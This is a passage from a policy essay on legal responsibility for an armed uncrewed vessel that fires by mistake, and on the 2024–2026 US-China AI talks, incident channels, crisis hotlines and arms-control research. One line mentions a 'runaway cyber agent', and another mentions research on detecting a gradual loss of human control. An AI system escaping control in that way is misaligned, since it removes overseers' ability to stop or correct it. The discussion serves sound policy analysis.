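States could be held to a stricter standard than ordinary reasonableness. A state might have to show that specialists had tried to hack the system, that the system had faced other autonomous systems in trials, and that it had performed to a very high standard. This seems justified for a weapon that can start a war without anyone deciding to, but governments that want such weapons quickly are unlikely to accept these requirements voluntarily.

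State A might instead plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to comply with the law. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which lawyers generally treat as customary law, allow this defence unless the state helped to cause the situation or had accepted the risk of it. A state that sends an armed AI system into disputed waters has arguably accepted the risk that the system will make a mistake.

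The defence would be stronger if a third state had secretly tampered with well-protected software. That state might then be responsible, particularly if it could foresee that the vessel would shoot at someone. The defence would be weaker if two uncrewed vessels had provoked each other, for example because one classified the other's jamming as the start of an attack. States now have enough of these vessels that such an encounter is easy to foresee, and they could test for it.

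Under IHL, a targeting decision during an armed conflict is similarly judged by whether a reasonable commander with the same information would have made it. The GGE's principle that people cannot transfer accountability to machines would prevent State A from simply blaming the software, but it sets no standard of care.

The hotline call can also matter legally, because State B may use force in self-defence only if force is necessary. Once State A has explained what it knows and recalled its vessels, and State B can see them leaving, State B will find it much harder to justify sinking one.

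### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the talks focused on military uses, but that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. Delegations with such different purposes would have had trouble agreeing on details such as what a vessel's log should contain.

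In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to open a new dialogue between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side in mid-September, in talks that *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) called the first official ones between the two countries devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described the exchanges, which took place during trade consultations, as candid and constructive.

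Trump and Xi met in Washington from 23 to 25 September. They set up a regular AI dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026). But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. By mid-November, the governments had not announced who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what either should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

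Al-Sayed considers the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, as a possible model. The centers exchange short, formatted messages around the clock, mainly the notices that arms control agreements require. Agreeing on a format for similar messages about AI incidents would force both governments to decide what counts as an incident. Al-Sayed's main reservation is that governments know what their own nuclear forces are doing, but may learn of an AI company's accident only if the company tells them. This is a good reason to require companies to report accidents. The problem matters less for an armed vessel, because the navy that owns it should be among the first to know.

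It is unclear whether the new channel would cover such a vessel. Bessent described it as a way to give notice of serious incidents involving either country's AI models, which fits a runaway cyber agent better than a vessel that misclassifies a searchlight as gunfire.

The new AI channel belongs to a dialogue that the US Treasury leads, and the US and Chinese armed forces have separate channels. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss ways to communicate quickly in a crisis, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that they also discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. The two sides then met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November for their annual review of the 2014 rules for encounters at sea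 and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). None of these accounts mentions AI or uncrewed vessels, so officers may have no agreed procedure for dealing with an uncrewed vessel that misfires.

While the officers were meeting in Shanghai, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This appears to go beyond the 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent first applied the pledge to "any military decisions" that AI makes, then to the launch of a "major military operation".

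The broad version would apply to State A's vessel and would be hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each shot. The narrow version would probably exclude the vessel, since a few seconds of gunfire is not a major operation, even if it leads to one. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

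A CISS commentary criticises China for not publicly setting out its aims for the AI dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape much of the agenda. China could add uncrewed vessels to the agenda. As early as February 2020, Chinese Senior Colonel Zhou Bo argued for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example.

Unofficial talks have lasted longer than the official ones. Tsinghua's researchers have worked with the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, since October 2019. The participants can't commit their governments to anything, which makes it easier to explore ideas but limits what the talks can achieve. CNAS adds that some participants may later take government jobs and bring what they learned to them.

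### A role for AI researchers

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, want AI researchers to take a leading part in designing arms control. They propose research on tools for verifying what military AI can do, on cooperation between adversaries and on detecting a gradual loss of human control. They also suggest monitoring how much computing power states use to develop military AI. Their model for bringing experts together is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons.

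Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge strong objections. Openness can reveal a weapon's vulnerabilities to an enemy. States have never agreed on a way to verify compliance with the 1972 ban on biological weapons, partly because the same research has peaceful uses and is spread across many private laboratories, and software may be even harder to verify. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026, so this is a poor time to ask for new treaties. Fujimoto and Benz reply that these difficulties make the risks more urgent, and that if arms control is too risky for now, states should at least develop AI cautiously and keep talking.

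Monitoring computing power seems poorly suited to the kind of accident described here. It might reveal the training of a very large model, but software that mistakes a searchlight for gunfire can run on a cheap computer and takes comparatively little computing power to train. Fujimoto and Benz themselves present the link between computing power and military risk as a hypothesis to test.

Researchers could contribute sooner by designing a common log format, a sealed replay test and a way to blur sensor footage without hiding what caused a shot. States would not have to give up a weapon for any of this, but researchers would need advice from people who know how patrol boats behave at night. Naval staffs, not scientists, negotiated the 1972 agreement in 18 days.
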